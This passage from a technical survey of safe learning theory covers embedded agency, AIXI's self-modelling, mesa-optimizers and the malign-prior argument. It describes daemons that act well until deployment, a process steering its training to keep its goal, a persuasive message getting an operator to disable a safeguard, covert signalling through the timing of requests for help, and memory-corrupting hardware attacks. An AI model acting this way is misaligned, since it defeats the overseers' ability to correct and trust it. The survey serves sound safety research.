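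Kosoy holds the advisor to the strictest standard, which lets her agent approach the best possible performance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* says her regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound in her theorem depends on the number of hypotheses instead. More importantly, the similarity-based results, unlike hers, need no list of possible environments, though they still need a known class of policies and a suitable measure of distance.

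### Recognising the unfamiliar in time

All these agents have to recognise when they do not know enough. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms need exact distances, which the later paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody yet knows how to build such a detector, or whether existing detectors measure a distance that satisfies local generalisation. Black ice can look much like a wet road to a camera, so an agent that compares images pixel by pixel might treat the ice as familiar and drive on without asking for help.

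Even rare failures of detection add up. Suppose an agent meets 5,000 unfamiliar situations and fails to recognize one in a thousand as unfamiliar, and that each failure has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 61%. The total risk can go to zero over longer runs only if the detector improves as the number of unfamiliar situations grows.

The Bayesian agents don't need distances, but they recognise danger only through their hypotheses. Kosoy's agent doesn't ask for help when every hypothesis on its list wrongly implies that the advisor might take the proposed action. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a much larger class of hypotheses, which makes this failure less likely but the calculation intractable.

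Help also has to arrive before the irreversible step. In all four models, the environment pauses while the agent decides whether to ask and the advisor answers, but a car at 100 km/h travels more than 80 metres in the three seconds a human driver might need to take over. The car must detect the danger at least that far ahead or have a safe way to slow down. Even then, the advisor may not understand a situation that the agent's own actions have created, as Kosoy's critic objected.

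*When to Ask for Help* (Xie et al., 2022) describes an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, and requests human intervention if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less intervention than existing methods. Asking for help afterwards is enough only if someone can repair the damage, so the method suits a robot stuck in a corner, which a person can lift out, but not one that has driven off a cliff.

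Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent with no advisor available might learn from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model does not include such learning, and it could help only with dangers that sometimes occur in a milder form.

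## What changes when the agent is part of its environment

In every model so far, the agent's mistakes do not damage the agent itself. After it falls into the pit, it still remembers everything and picks the best action available there. A real machine might not be able to, because the fall may break the processor that chooses its actions.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems this raises. They list four ways in which an embedded agent differs from a player outside the game:

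- It has no well-defined input and output channels. Heat, a power cut or a falling object can affect it without passing through its sensors.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't store an exact model of it, and the true environment lies outside its hypothesis class.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself, which means it can also make itself worse.
- It consists of parts like those of the rest of the world. These parts can break, or work against the agent as a whole.

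### The anvil

The standard example is a robot that drops an anvil on its own computer, which runs AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that this machine has no good reason to expect the blow to end its experiences. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it may expect to see better once the camera is out of the way. AIXI's definition assumes that its future actions will follow from its memories and later observations, so AIXI can't consider that damage might change how it chooses.

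Bensinger's essay is a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI, who first proposes a scanner that reports the state of the machine's own transistors. The machine could learn to predict these readings very well, but it would treat them like any other observation. Accurate predictions would not lead it to expect its choices to depend on the transistors.

The defender then proposes something like pain, where an engineer lowers the reward whenever the arm starts to lift the anvil, so the machine learns to leave it alone. This works for dangers that the engineer foresees and that give some warning. But a mountain rescue robot has to work close to cliffs, where one wrong step is fatal. The robot also learns what the engineer will punish, which may differ from what is dangerous. If it notices that punishments stop when nobody is near the button, it has a reason to test the edge when nobody is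 there. To outweigh a possible large reward at the bottom of the cliff, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the robot could still earn.

### Observations that end

Under the formal definition, not all of AIXI's hypotheses supply a next observation forever, although a common version of the anvil argument claims they do. Some programs stop producing output, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. AIXI's hypothesis class therefore includes semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1.

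Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. After history $h$ and action $a$, hypothesis $\nu$ gives this chance as

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible next observations and rewards. If there are two possibilities with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.1. An agent that receives no further observation takes no further action, because its policy needs the next observation to continue.

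Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves as if death were an inescapable state with a reward of 0 at every step. Death is therefore an ordinary trap when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that knows its environment and can earn 0.6 per step will avoid certain death.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.4 per step but death is still worth 0, so the same machine seeks death. Subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change behaviour in most reinforcement learning models, but it does here because the value of death is fixed at 0. Death is then no longer a trap, since it raises the agent's long-run value. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent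 would be dangerous too.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as that interpretation. They calculate expected utilities with Choquet integrals, a tool for incomplete probabilities, and recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. The choice of interpretation matters when rewards are negative. An agent that assumes the worst about the missing 10% of cases expects −1 per step in them instead of 0, so it no longer has a reason to seek them out.

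### Why survival makes AIXI bolder

AIXI can therefore represent its own death, but it can't learn from it. Suppose the true environment carries a 1% risk of death at every step. AIXI's class also contains a safe twin, with the same observations in the same proportions but no risk. Each step the agent survives lowers the weight of the risky environment relative to its twin by 1%. If these are the only two hypotheses and they start with equal weight, the agent's beliefs change as follows:

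| Steps survived | Credence in the risky environment | Estimated risk at the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.0065% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00004% | 1% |

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk of death from the actions it takes goes to zero, even when the true risk does not. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment over an otherwise identical safe one, and the agent never observes its own death.

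The agent is still applying Bayes's rule correctly. Suppose a million machines start, half in each environment. After 100 steps, about 183,000 machines in the risky environment and all 500,000 in the safe one are still running, so 27% of the survivors are at risk. Their credence is right on average across all survivors. But those in the risky environment underestimate the danger by a factor of almost four, so a guarantee that holds on average is of little use to them.

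An agent that avoids a danger learns nothing about whether it is real. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is a fatal jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps observes the same things it would if the jump were harmless, so its relative belief in the two possibilities stays the same as in its prior. Its fear of the cliff therefore has to come from the prior.

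Bensinger doubts that AIXI's prior would lead it to expect its observations to end after a fall. A program that predicts this needs an extra rule for stopping, so it has a lower prior weight than one that predicts more of the same. A defender of AIXI answers that it would easily predict zeros forever after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2. Bensinger agrees, but points out that a robot's experiences don't count down like this before it reaches a cliff. His objection is strong for a machine that has never seen anything break. Whether it holds for an experienced machine depends on what the machine can learn from smaller accidents and from other machines.

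### Learning from damage and from other machines

In *The Problem with AIXI*, the defender suggests holding a magnet to one of the machine's fuses so that the machine notices its right arm slowing down. After many such lessons, it might adopt the hypothesis that its actions will have no effect once the anvil falls. This hypothesis describes an ordinary environment with a trap, since what happens still depends only on the agent's past actions. AIXI can consider it without supposing that its own computation happens inside the metal case.

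Bensinger replies that the machine may instead conclude that complete destruction would set it free, much as some people believe that brain damage impairs the mind but death releases it. Both hypotheses are in AIXI's class, so the disagreement is about how much weight each should have after the lessons, which neither side calculates.

A machine has more difficulty learning from tampering with the circuits that choose its actions. Suppose an electrode makes the machine press "left" when its calculation gave "right". If its history records only the press, the machine treats "left" as its own choice and learns nothing about the electrode. If it also recomputes what it would have chosen, it can notice the mismatch and learn that physical interference overrides its choices. It would then see an anvil as a way to lose control permanently. But learning this way requires an intact memory. As Bensinger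 notes, punishing a machine for tampering with its memory teaches it little if the tampering makes it forget.

People also learn about death by seeing it happen to others. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't do this, because it has no hypothesis in which it is one of the machines it sees. In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested letting such machines study themselves in mirrors before they met. Another reader objected that one machine's destruction would be just another observation for its twin, whose own observations would continue. The first reader then proposed connecting several AIXItl machines so that each could read the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil falls on one, the rest see its record turn to garbage. The shortest explanation of all the records might treat every machine alike, and so predict garbage for the next machine under an anvil.

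This reply has some merit, because a machine can generalise from the records of other machines to its own without understanding what it is. But an AIXItl machine is too large for its hypothesis class to contain an exact model of it, so it would have to find a rough description that covers both itself and the others. The discussion includes no proof that it would find one.

### Predicting one's own actions

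A more direct approach is to let the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, called joint AIXI, in their paper on embeddedness failures. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history, including its actions. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of these hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter allow the sequence of actions to be as unhelpful as possible.

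Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, its predictions never settle on this rule. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic environment in the class from an unending history, whatever the actions. The failure is therefore narrower than critics had assumed. Wyeth and Hutter also note that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so whether it would behave badly in practice remains open.

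They favour another variant, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can consult a special oracle. This makes the hypothesis class large enough to include agents like reflective AIXI itself. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they think it is unclear how the agent would handle improvements to itself. Kosoy adds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that many such oracles exist, and that the method works only if every agent uses the same one.

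Even perfect logic about oneself can go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5:

1. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".
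2. If the agent finds a proof of $P$, it takes the 5 and gets 5. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
3. The agent can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable.
4. The agent finds the proof of $P$ and takes the 5.

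More thinking doesn't correct this error. As with a dogmatic prior, the agent's mistaken view of an action keeps it from taking that action and learning that the view is wrong. The larger sum stays available, so this is not a trap, but the agent may lose as much as it would in one.

### Irreversible choices and choices that change the chooser

The anvil combines two problems that are easy to confuse. One is how to learn when mistakes are final. The other is how to choose when an action may change the way the agent makes later choices. Each can occur without the other:

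| | The agent can recover | The agent cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Its way of choosing stays the same | Pulling the worse arm of a bandit | Pressing the wrong button in the two-button world |
| Its way of choosing changes | Going on standby until an engineer wakes it | Overwriting its only program |

Irreversible traps are a problem even with a perfect Cartesian boundary. A video game with one life and no saved positions can't harm the player, but one wrong press still ends the game. Making AIXI aware of its own hardware would not let it determine which of the two buttons is good.

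Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give a formal model of the second problem. The policy can change from one step to the next:

$$\pi_{t+1}=C_{s_t,a_t}(\pi_t).$$

The function $C$ describes how the current state and action alter the policy, apart from ordinary learning. An agent can predict the results of a policy in two ways. In a "self-corruption unaware" prediction, the agent assumes that it will follow the policy at every later step. In a "self-corruption aware" prediction, it assumes only that it starts with the policy, and takes into account any later changes to the policy.

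Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per step and has ten steps left. Flipping a switch gives a reward of 1 at the first step, but replaces the machine's program with one that does nothing and earns 0 from then on. The unaware prediction for flipping the switch is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$, compared with 5 for leaving it alone, so a machine that uses this prediction flips it. The aware prediction for flipping it is 1, so a machine that uses that prediction leaves the switch alone.

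This example also exposes a gap in the formal definition of a trap. The long-run value in Kosoy's test assumes that the agent plays ideally after the action. If the state describes only the outside world, flipping the switch doesn't lower this value, because an ideal player could still earn 0.5 per step, even though the machine can no longer play that way. For the switch to count as a trap, the state has to include the program the machine is running, and the value after the flip has to be what the new program will actually earn.

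### Destruction, damaged memory and changed goals

With this correction, embedded agents face several traps that a player outside the game does not. Destruction is the simplest because it is equivalent to a state with no exit and no reward.

Losing memory is harmful only if the agent can't safely learn the same things again. In a bandit problem, it can repeat its experiments, losing only some time. If it learned about a cliff from an advisor who has since left, forgetting the warning may be fatal. A participant in the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI* proposed that AIXItl could protect itself by writing programs that back up its memory and restore it later. For instance, if another party wanted a certain register empty, the program could first save the contents to a hard drive. The loss is then temporary, provided the agent foresees the danger and the restoring program survives.

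An embedded agent may also face deliberate tampering. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring showing that when the environment can modify agents' memories, agents that choose partly at random can earn more reward than deterministic ones, because the environment can't predict what they will do. If an agent has a perfect boundary and knows its environment, it gains nothing on average by randomising, since some deterministic policy is always at least as good.

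Changed goals may be the hardest trap to escape. A machine may still try to recover lost memory, but it has no reason to restore goals it no longer holds. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that improves itself can be sure of keeping its original goals. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 0.1 per step. Each upgrade raises its reward by 10% but has a 5% chance of replacing its goals, after which its reward is zero by the original standard. A single upgrade therefore raises expected reward by 4.5%. After 20 upgrades, the machine has a 36% chance of still having its original goals, in which case it receives about 0.67 per step. Its expected reward has risen to 0.24 per step, so a Bayes-optimal agent with no better option accepts every upgrade, although it will probably lose its original goals along the way.

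The agent also has to judge the upgrade by its present goals. If it used the goals it would have afterwards, it would see no loss in replacing its present ones. It might even choose goals that any outcome would satisfy.

### Other agents remember

An embedded agent usually shares its world with others, who remember what it does. According to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the environment is irreversible by design if nobody can erase these memories, but if someone can, the usual learning theory fails in other ways.

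As with the locking door, irreversibility alone does not make a trap. Whether there is a trap depends on how the other agent uses its memory. Suppose an honest deal with a trading partner earns the agent 0.6 and cheating earns 1. If a cheated partner refuses to trade for the next ten rounds, the agent gains 0.4 and then loses 6, but its long-run value is unchanged. If the partner refuses forever, the agent's long-run value falls from 0.6 to 0.

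The agent may be unable to tell these partners apart before it cheats. An agent safely outside the world would lose the same partner, so the boundary is not the cause of the loss here either.

Erasing the partner's memory would undo the damage, but if one agent can do this, others may be able to erase the learner's memory. Regret bounds normally assume that the agent keeps its whole history. An agent that loses its history can repeat a mistake any number of times without learning from it.

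## Daemons, and the line between Cartesian and non-Cartesian ones

An agent that searches through many possible programs or plans may find one that pursues a goal of its own. Such an unintended process is called a daemon. *Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, gives the classic example of humans as daemons of natural selection. Selection favoured DNA that made many copies of itself, and eventually some DNA built brains that could plan. At first, the goals of those brains mostly led to more offspring. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals no longer matched reproduction.

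The entry asks for at least one of the following wherever an AI system optimises something:

- The optimisation is too weak to produce a daemon, and the designers know this.
- The search covers only simple objects, none of which could be a daemon.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid building anything that reasons independently.
- Any reasoning system the AI builds has the same goals and safety properties as the AI itself.

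According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list in 2003, and the Arbital entry probably dates from 2016. Jessica Taylor wrote two posts on daemons at MIRI in February 2017. In one, she asked whether daemons are a problem for ideal agents, and in the other, she predicted that maximally efficient agents would have an "anti-daemon immune system".

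*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines the later term "mesa-optimizer" as something that carries out a search and was itself found by a search. For example, a training process that looks for a neural network that plays chess well has found a mesa-optimizer if the network looks ahead and compares positions, but not if it has just memorised good moves. A mesa-optimizer may be harmless, since its goal may be exactly what the designers wanted, but this is difficult to know.

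Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, finds this definition too vague for proofs because nobody has specified what counts as an internal search. One alternative is to bound a system's error rate on new cases, which would cover errors from daemons and every other source. But a system with a low error rate could still make an error at the worst possible moment, so Demski also suggests weighting errors by their importance.

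### Why a strong search may keep a daemon

Demski's core argument has four steps:

1. A rich hypothesis class contains some malign optimisers, even if they are a tiny share of it.
2. A powerful search discards almost everything except the hypotheses that score very well.
3. Some malign optimisers score very well.
4. The search may therefore return one of them.

Suppose a class contains a trillion programs, of which a million are malign optimisers, and a search keeps the thousand programs with the best scores. A program picked at random from the whole class has a one-in-a-million chance of being malign. But a malign optimiser that understands the test has a reason to score well, because a low score would eliminate it. If a hundred malign optimisers are among the thousand programs kept, a program picked at random from that thousand has a one-in-ten chance of being malign.

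These numbers are invented, and the argument includes none. It shows that good scores are not enough to rule out daemons, but it doesn't show that daemons are common. Demski thinks the central problem is that nobody has a strong argument for excluding them. Researchers often describe how a daemon might arise, for example by analogy with evolution, but refuting one such account doesn't show that daemons can't arise in another way.

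### Inside and outside the official channels

Kosoy distinguishes daemons by how they do harm. A Cartesian daemon affects the world only through the outputs the designers gave the system, and the computation runs as the designers' model of the software predicts. It would be dangerous even if the Cartesian boundary were perfect. A non-Cartesian daemon needs a gap in that boundary. It may exploit a physical side effect of the computation, or break into the surrounding software from within. A single daemon could do both, so the terms classify methods of attack rather than types of daemon.

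Demski compares three concerns with Kosoy's terms. A system that behaves well in training but pursues an unwanted goal after deployment contains a Cartesian daemon, while a model that manipulates its hardware contains a non-Cartesian one. Demski's example of the latter is a "row-hammer" attack, in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change value. The third concern is that an imperfect search could be manipulated, and Demski is not sure which kind of daemon this involves.

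Kosoy's definition suggests a test. An attack is Cartesian if it would still work when the machine is sealed, releases nothing except its official outputs, and runs exactly as the designers' model says.

| Case | Would it work in the sealed machine? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor answers a million questions correctly, then gets a crucial one wrong | Yes | Cartesian |
| A permitted message persuades the operator to switch off a safeguard | Yes | Cartesian |
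| A process chooses its answers in training so that training preserves its goal | Yes, if it acts only through its answers | Cartesian on this test |
| A program changes neighbouring memory cells while it runs | No | Non-Cartesian |

The persuasive message is a Cartesian attack. It has large effects outside the machine, but it leaves through an official output channel, so an agent's hypotheses can represent those effects. Kosoy's treatment of corruption covers such a message if the advisor would never send it. If the operator then connects the machine to a network, later attacks may use other channels.

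Interference with training is harder to classify because "the designers' model" can mean two things. Training usually improves a network through small adjustments without finding the best possible one. A process inside the network might answer in a way that steers those adjustments. If the designers' model is only the rule for making adjustments, the machine has followed it exactly and the attack is Cartesian. If the designers also assumed that training would find the best network, that assumption has failed and the attack is non-Cartesian. Overwriting the stored training scores through a memory fault would be non-Cartesian on either reading.

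This affects what protection a theorem can give. Kosoy argues that the regret bounds that make an agent safe in general also control its Cartesian daemons. But such a bound applies only to an algorithm that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so a proof about exact Bayesian updating does not cover a network found by an imperfect search.

John Wentworth argued in the comments on Demski's post that manipulation of imperfect search is the only real problem of this kind. If the designers get the objective, the data and the prior right, the best solution is good by definition, and only a faulty search can miss it. Demski replied that designers have to solve the problem of agents inside the prior whatever they call it. The two disagree largely about classification, but Wentworth's version identifies the problem that would remain if someone found a perfect prior.

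Researchers also dispute whether a process could protect its goal during training at all. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider a network trained to imitate people, in which one part predicts what a person would do and a scheming part passes the prediction on while it waits for deployment. A fixed rule could pass the prediction on just as well, so training should replace the scheming part or put it to better use. The scheming part's only useful choice during training is also whether to endorse the prediction, which gives it little control over how training adjusts its many parameters.

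Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument is not conclusive. It is most convincing when the scheming part and the predicting part are separate. They also note that the examples in *Risks from Learned Optimization* are of agents trained by reward, so their own conclusion about imitation does not settle those cases.

### The argument that a simplicity prior is malign

The main example of a Cartesian daemon comes from Paul Christiano, who argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior is malign. This prior is the counterpart of AIXI's for pure prediction, and it gives more weight to data that short programs can produce. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might use it to predict the answer that a person will write down after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so that they can act on that answer today.

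Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and Cohen and Hutter each restate Christiano's argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The predictor considers every program that reproduces the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, are very short and produce complex patterns. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes.
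3. Some of these beings work out that predictors elsewhere use this prior for important decisions, and want to influence the decisions.
4. They choose an important predictor and reproduce its data at a place in their own universe that a short program would read as output.
5. Programs that read this place have at least as much weight as the honest explanation of the data.
6. At a crucial moment, the beings change the output. The predictor gives a false answer, and people act on it.

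The beings could, for instance, replace the person's answer with instructions for building a machine that serves the beings.

The earlier data give no warning. Suppose an honest program has a length of $K_h$ bits, a malign one has a length of $K_m$ bits, and both have made the same correct predictions. Their relative weight is still

$$\frac{w_m}{w_h}=2^{K_h-K_m}.$$

If the malign program is three bits shorter, it has eight times the weight of the honest one. With no other hypotheses, the predictor assigns 89% probability to the false answer. Once people learn the true answer, the malign program loses all its weight, but they may already have acted. If the action was irreversible, one error in, say, a million predictions was enough to trap them. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski gives this as the reason a low average error is not enough to make a prior safe.

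### Objections to the premises

Few people dispute that short programs can describe rich universes. The first serious objection, which the blogger nostalgebraist raises in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument*, is that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. Beings in these universes therefore can't use the prior themselves or simulate anyone who does, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where someone uses it.

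A reply to nostalgebraist grants that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but says that such gaps are common. The beings may also not need exact numbers. A person can know that a bank relies on credit scores, and how to improve one, without being able to reproduce the formula. The premise is therefore possible, though nobody has shown how accurately the beings would have to understand the predictor.

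A Solomonoff predictor weighs a program only by its length and its outputs, so plotting by beings inside a simulated universe does not count against the program that simulates them. This answers another objection, that a predictor simulating the beings could detect their plans and reject them.

Cohen and Hutter doubt the motive in premise 3. The beings would have to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never verify, for a very abstract reward. Different groups might also want different false answers, and some might prefer the true one, so it is unclear which answer would get the most weight.

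Cohen and Hutter's main objection is to premise 5. Christiano began by observing that an honest program must specify both the laws of our universe and the place in it where the data come from, which may take many bits. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings must also pick out that place. If they choose at random, their chance of choosing the right one is correspondingly small. They could improve their odds by choosing only among places with important predictors, but a program could narrow the choice in the same way without simulating any beings.

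An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an honest program takes 300 bits, and picking our data from among all important places takes 200. Defining "important" directly takes another $d$ bits. Alternatively, a program can use $u$ bits to specify a universe whose inhabitants work out for themselves which places are important.

| $d$ | $u$ | Honest program | Direct choice of an important place | Choice made by simulated beings | Result |
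|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90 | 300 | 320 | 290 | The beings' program outweighs the honest one by about 1,000 to 1 |
| 60 | 90 | 300 | 260 | 290 | The direct choice outweighs the beings' program by about a billion to 1 |
| 120 | 130 | 300 | 320 | 330 | The honest program outweighs the beings' program by about a billion to 1 |

The beings have the most influence only in the first row. Cohen and Hutter expect $d$ to be smaller than $u$, because describing beings who choose an important place seems to require everything in the direct description and more. A defender can reply that importance is hard to define in a program, but the beings recognise it because they care about the result. Nobody knows the real values of $d$ and $u$, so neither side has established its conclusion.

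Wyeth once rejected the argument for a different reason. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he recalls thinking that if a good predictor gives serious weight to being in a simulation, people should too, in which case the predictor has made no mistake. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that if the malign explanation were simplest, we should also believe that a demon has been feeding us our observations. Wyeth is now partly persuaded by the malign prior argument, because Solomonoff induction does not account for the fact that it is running on a computer. The simulated beings can reason that someone built the predictor and relies on it, but the predictor's prior does not include this information.

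A sceptical commenter on Wyeth's post replies that the argument may fail when formalised, and that a real machine could only approximate Solomonoff induction. The Solomonoff prior depends on a choice of programming language, and its defenders usually answer that different versions converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this answer is in tension with relying on computable approximations. A result about the ideal prior, whether reassuring or alarming, may therefore not apply to a machine someone could build.

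But Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace the original. If so, a better definition of the prior would not be enough to remove the problem.

Kosoy proposed a defence based on delegation. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is on Earth or in a simulation run by a malign superintelligence. As long as the same action is best under both hypotheses, the uncertainty does no harm. When the best actions differ, the agent delegates to an advisor. The advisor acts as a person on Earth would, and the agent discards the simulation hypothesis.

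This works only if the agent still takes the Earth hypothesis seriously. In the first row of the table, the honest program has about 0.1% of the combined weight of the honest and malign programs. Kosoy's delegation algorithm with $\eta = 0.01$ would discard it before the advisor could help. She acknowledges that the attack might succeed if the malign hypothesis were overwhelmingly more likely. One remedy she suggests is to count the agent's own source code as a single unit of complexity, which might considerably reduce the number of bits needed to specify where Earth is in the universe. (Her later theory, which changes what a hypothesis describes, comes up in a later section.)

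### Penalties on length

A natural response to daemons is to give complicated hypotheses less weight. A malign optimiser needs a model of the world, a goal and a way of planning, while an honest predictor seems to need only the model.

Demski gives several reasons why this may not help. If the data involve people, an honest model already has to describe goals and planning, and a daemon can reuse that description. A model of ordinary text may even include facts about how people train AI systems, which would help a daemon decide when to act. Occam's razor suggests only that the correct hypothesis is among the shortest, and another short one may be malign.

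It may also be possible to turn any honest program into a malign one with a short insertion, such as an instruction to give a certain false answer on a certain date. If the insertion takes 40 bits, a Bayesian predictor gives the altered program about a trillionth of the original's weight, which is usually small enough to ignore. But a search that accepts any program of reasonable length with a good record might return the altered one. The possibility of such insertions makes it hard to guarantee that malign programs are much longer than honest ones, but it doesn't prove that daemons dominate a simplicity prior.

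### Penalties on running time

Another idea is to penalise computation, since planning takes time and simulating a whole civilisation takes a lot of it. An extreme version looks for the circuit with the fewest logic gates that does the task. A lookup table, which stores an answer for each input, would do no planning, but it needs about $10^{30}$ entries for inputs of 100 bits. The penalty favours any method that gets the same answers with fewer gates, and much of classical AI consists of clever methods for avoiding enormous tables. Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed cases in which the smallest circuit is harmful, though Demski considers neither conclusive.

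A third approach adds the two penalties. A program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps gets a cost of

$$\ell + f(t).$$

With $f(t)=\log_2 t$, this is called Levin complexity, and doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. A designer can choose a stricter $f$. Suppose a program needs 100 bits of information. Storing them adds 100 to the total, while computing them in time $t$ adds $f(t)$, ignoring the length of the instructions.

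| Time penalty $f(t)$ | Computing is cheaper than storing for up to |
|---|---|
| $\log_2 t$ | about $10^{30}$ steps |
| $\sqrt{t}$ | 10,000 steps |

The stricter penalty rules out most long calculations, but Demski doubts that it rules out intelligence. A human brain does at most a fixed amount of computation per second, so its total computation grows only in proportion to the length of its output. The total computation of any program that must keep producing output grows at least this fast.

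A daemon could also spread its computation over many outputs. Suppose it needs a billion steps to find a password that will trigger its attack, and it can do 1,000 steps per output without a noticeable penalty. A traffic control system that produces an output every second would finish the calculation in less than twelve days. Designers can't avoid this by favouring programs that stop early, because they need the system to keep running.

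Some researchers argue that time penalties make the problem worse, because a process with little time gains more from choosing deliberately what to compute. Demski sees too little evidence to say whether these penalties help or harm. They may make some attacks less likely, but nobody has found a penalty that provably excludes daemons and still leaves the system able to do difficult tasks.

### Requiring hypotheses to agree

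Michael Cohen proposed a different defence in a 2021 post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Instead of trying to remove every malign hypothesis, the system limits what such a hypothesis can do. Demski calls the method the consensus algorithm:

1. Collect a set of plausible hypotheses, such as the 100 with the highest weights.
2. Ask each for a prediction.
3. If they all agree, output that prediction. Otherwise, ask a person for the right answer.
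4. Discard the hypotheses that were wrong, and add others that have now become plausible enough.

If one of the 100 is honest and always correct, the other 99 cannot make the system give a false answer. They can only agree with the honest one or force the system to ask for help. Kosoy's delegating agent and the pessimistic agent described earlier use a similar check before they act.

The guarantee depends on including an honest hypothesis. With deep learning, the designers might train 100 networks and hope that at least one is safe. Demski estimates that if each run has a 10% chance of being safe, about ten runs give a high chance of success, but ten independent runs give about 65%, and a 99% chance takes 44 runs. If each run has only a 0.01% chance, a 99% chance takes about 46,000 runs. The runs are also probably not independent, and if a training method always produces unsafe networks,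 repeating it doesn't help.

The system also has to keep the honest hypothesis among those it considers. In a complicated world, even an honest hypothesis is sometimes wrong, and a malign one may predict better by luck. If the system then discards the honest hypothesis, the remaining ones can all give the same false answer. Cohen suggested that imitation avoids this, since a computer can be bigger than the person it models. Demski replied that an exact model of a person would be one among at least $10^{100}$ possibilities, far too many to run at once.

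Demski considers control over requests for help the most serious weakness. A malign hypothesis can trigger a request at any time by disagreeing, and a self-driving car that stops to ask during an emergency manoeuvre may crash. The timing of the disagreement also carries information. A hypothesis that chooses one moment in a million to disagree can send about 20 bits to whoever is watching. If its prediction was definitely wrong, the system discards the hypothesis afterwards, but another malign hypothesis can send the next part of the message.

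A long trial period does not remove this danger. Requests become rarer over time, but a program can behave perfectly for an extremely long time before it first disagrees. The longest possible wait grows with program length faster than any computable function, so the designers can't calculate in advance how long a trial would be enough. Even a Turing machine with only five states can run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

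### Harm before there is an output

All these weaknesses concern what the system outputs or when it asks for help. A non-Cartesian daemon can do harm without affecting either. The consensus algorithm has to run each hypothesis to get its prediction. If running one changes nearby memory, the harm happens before the system compares any predictions. Rejecting the prediction, asking a person for help or discarding the hypothesis afterwards does not undo the change.

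Running more hypotheses can make false answers less likely, but it can also increase the risk of harmful physical side effects. If each of 100 programs independently has a 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one program does is about 9.5%.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an internal agent would probably never discover how to cause such effects. Suppose a process inside a predictor decides what to compute next. It could believe that its choices affect only the computation, or that they also affect the outside world through the hardware. Because computers are built to prevent accidental effects, both beliefs fit its experience equally well. The first is simpler, and a process that holds it has no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

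This is a good reason not to expect every internal planner to attack its hardware. It is weaker for the simulated beings in Christiano's argument, which assumes that they reason about the machine running them. It also does not cover a program that happens to cause harm without any beliefs about the outside world.

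## Non-Cartesian daemons: when running a computation has side effects

An agent that thinks by running unfamiliar programs relies on those programs being harmless to run. Kosoy has proposed an agent that runs many such programs to cope with traps.

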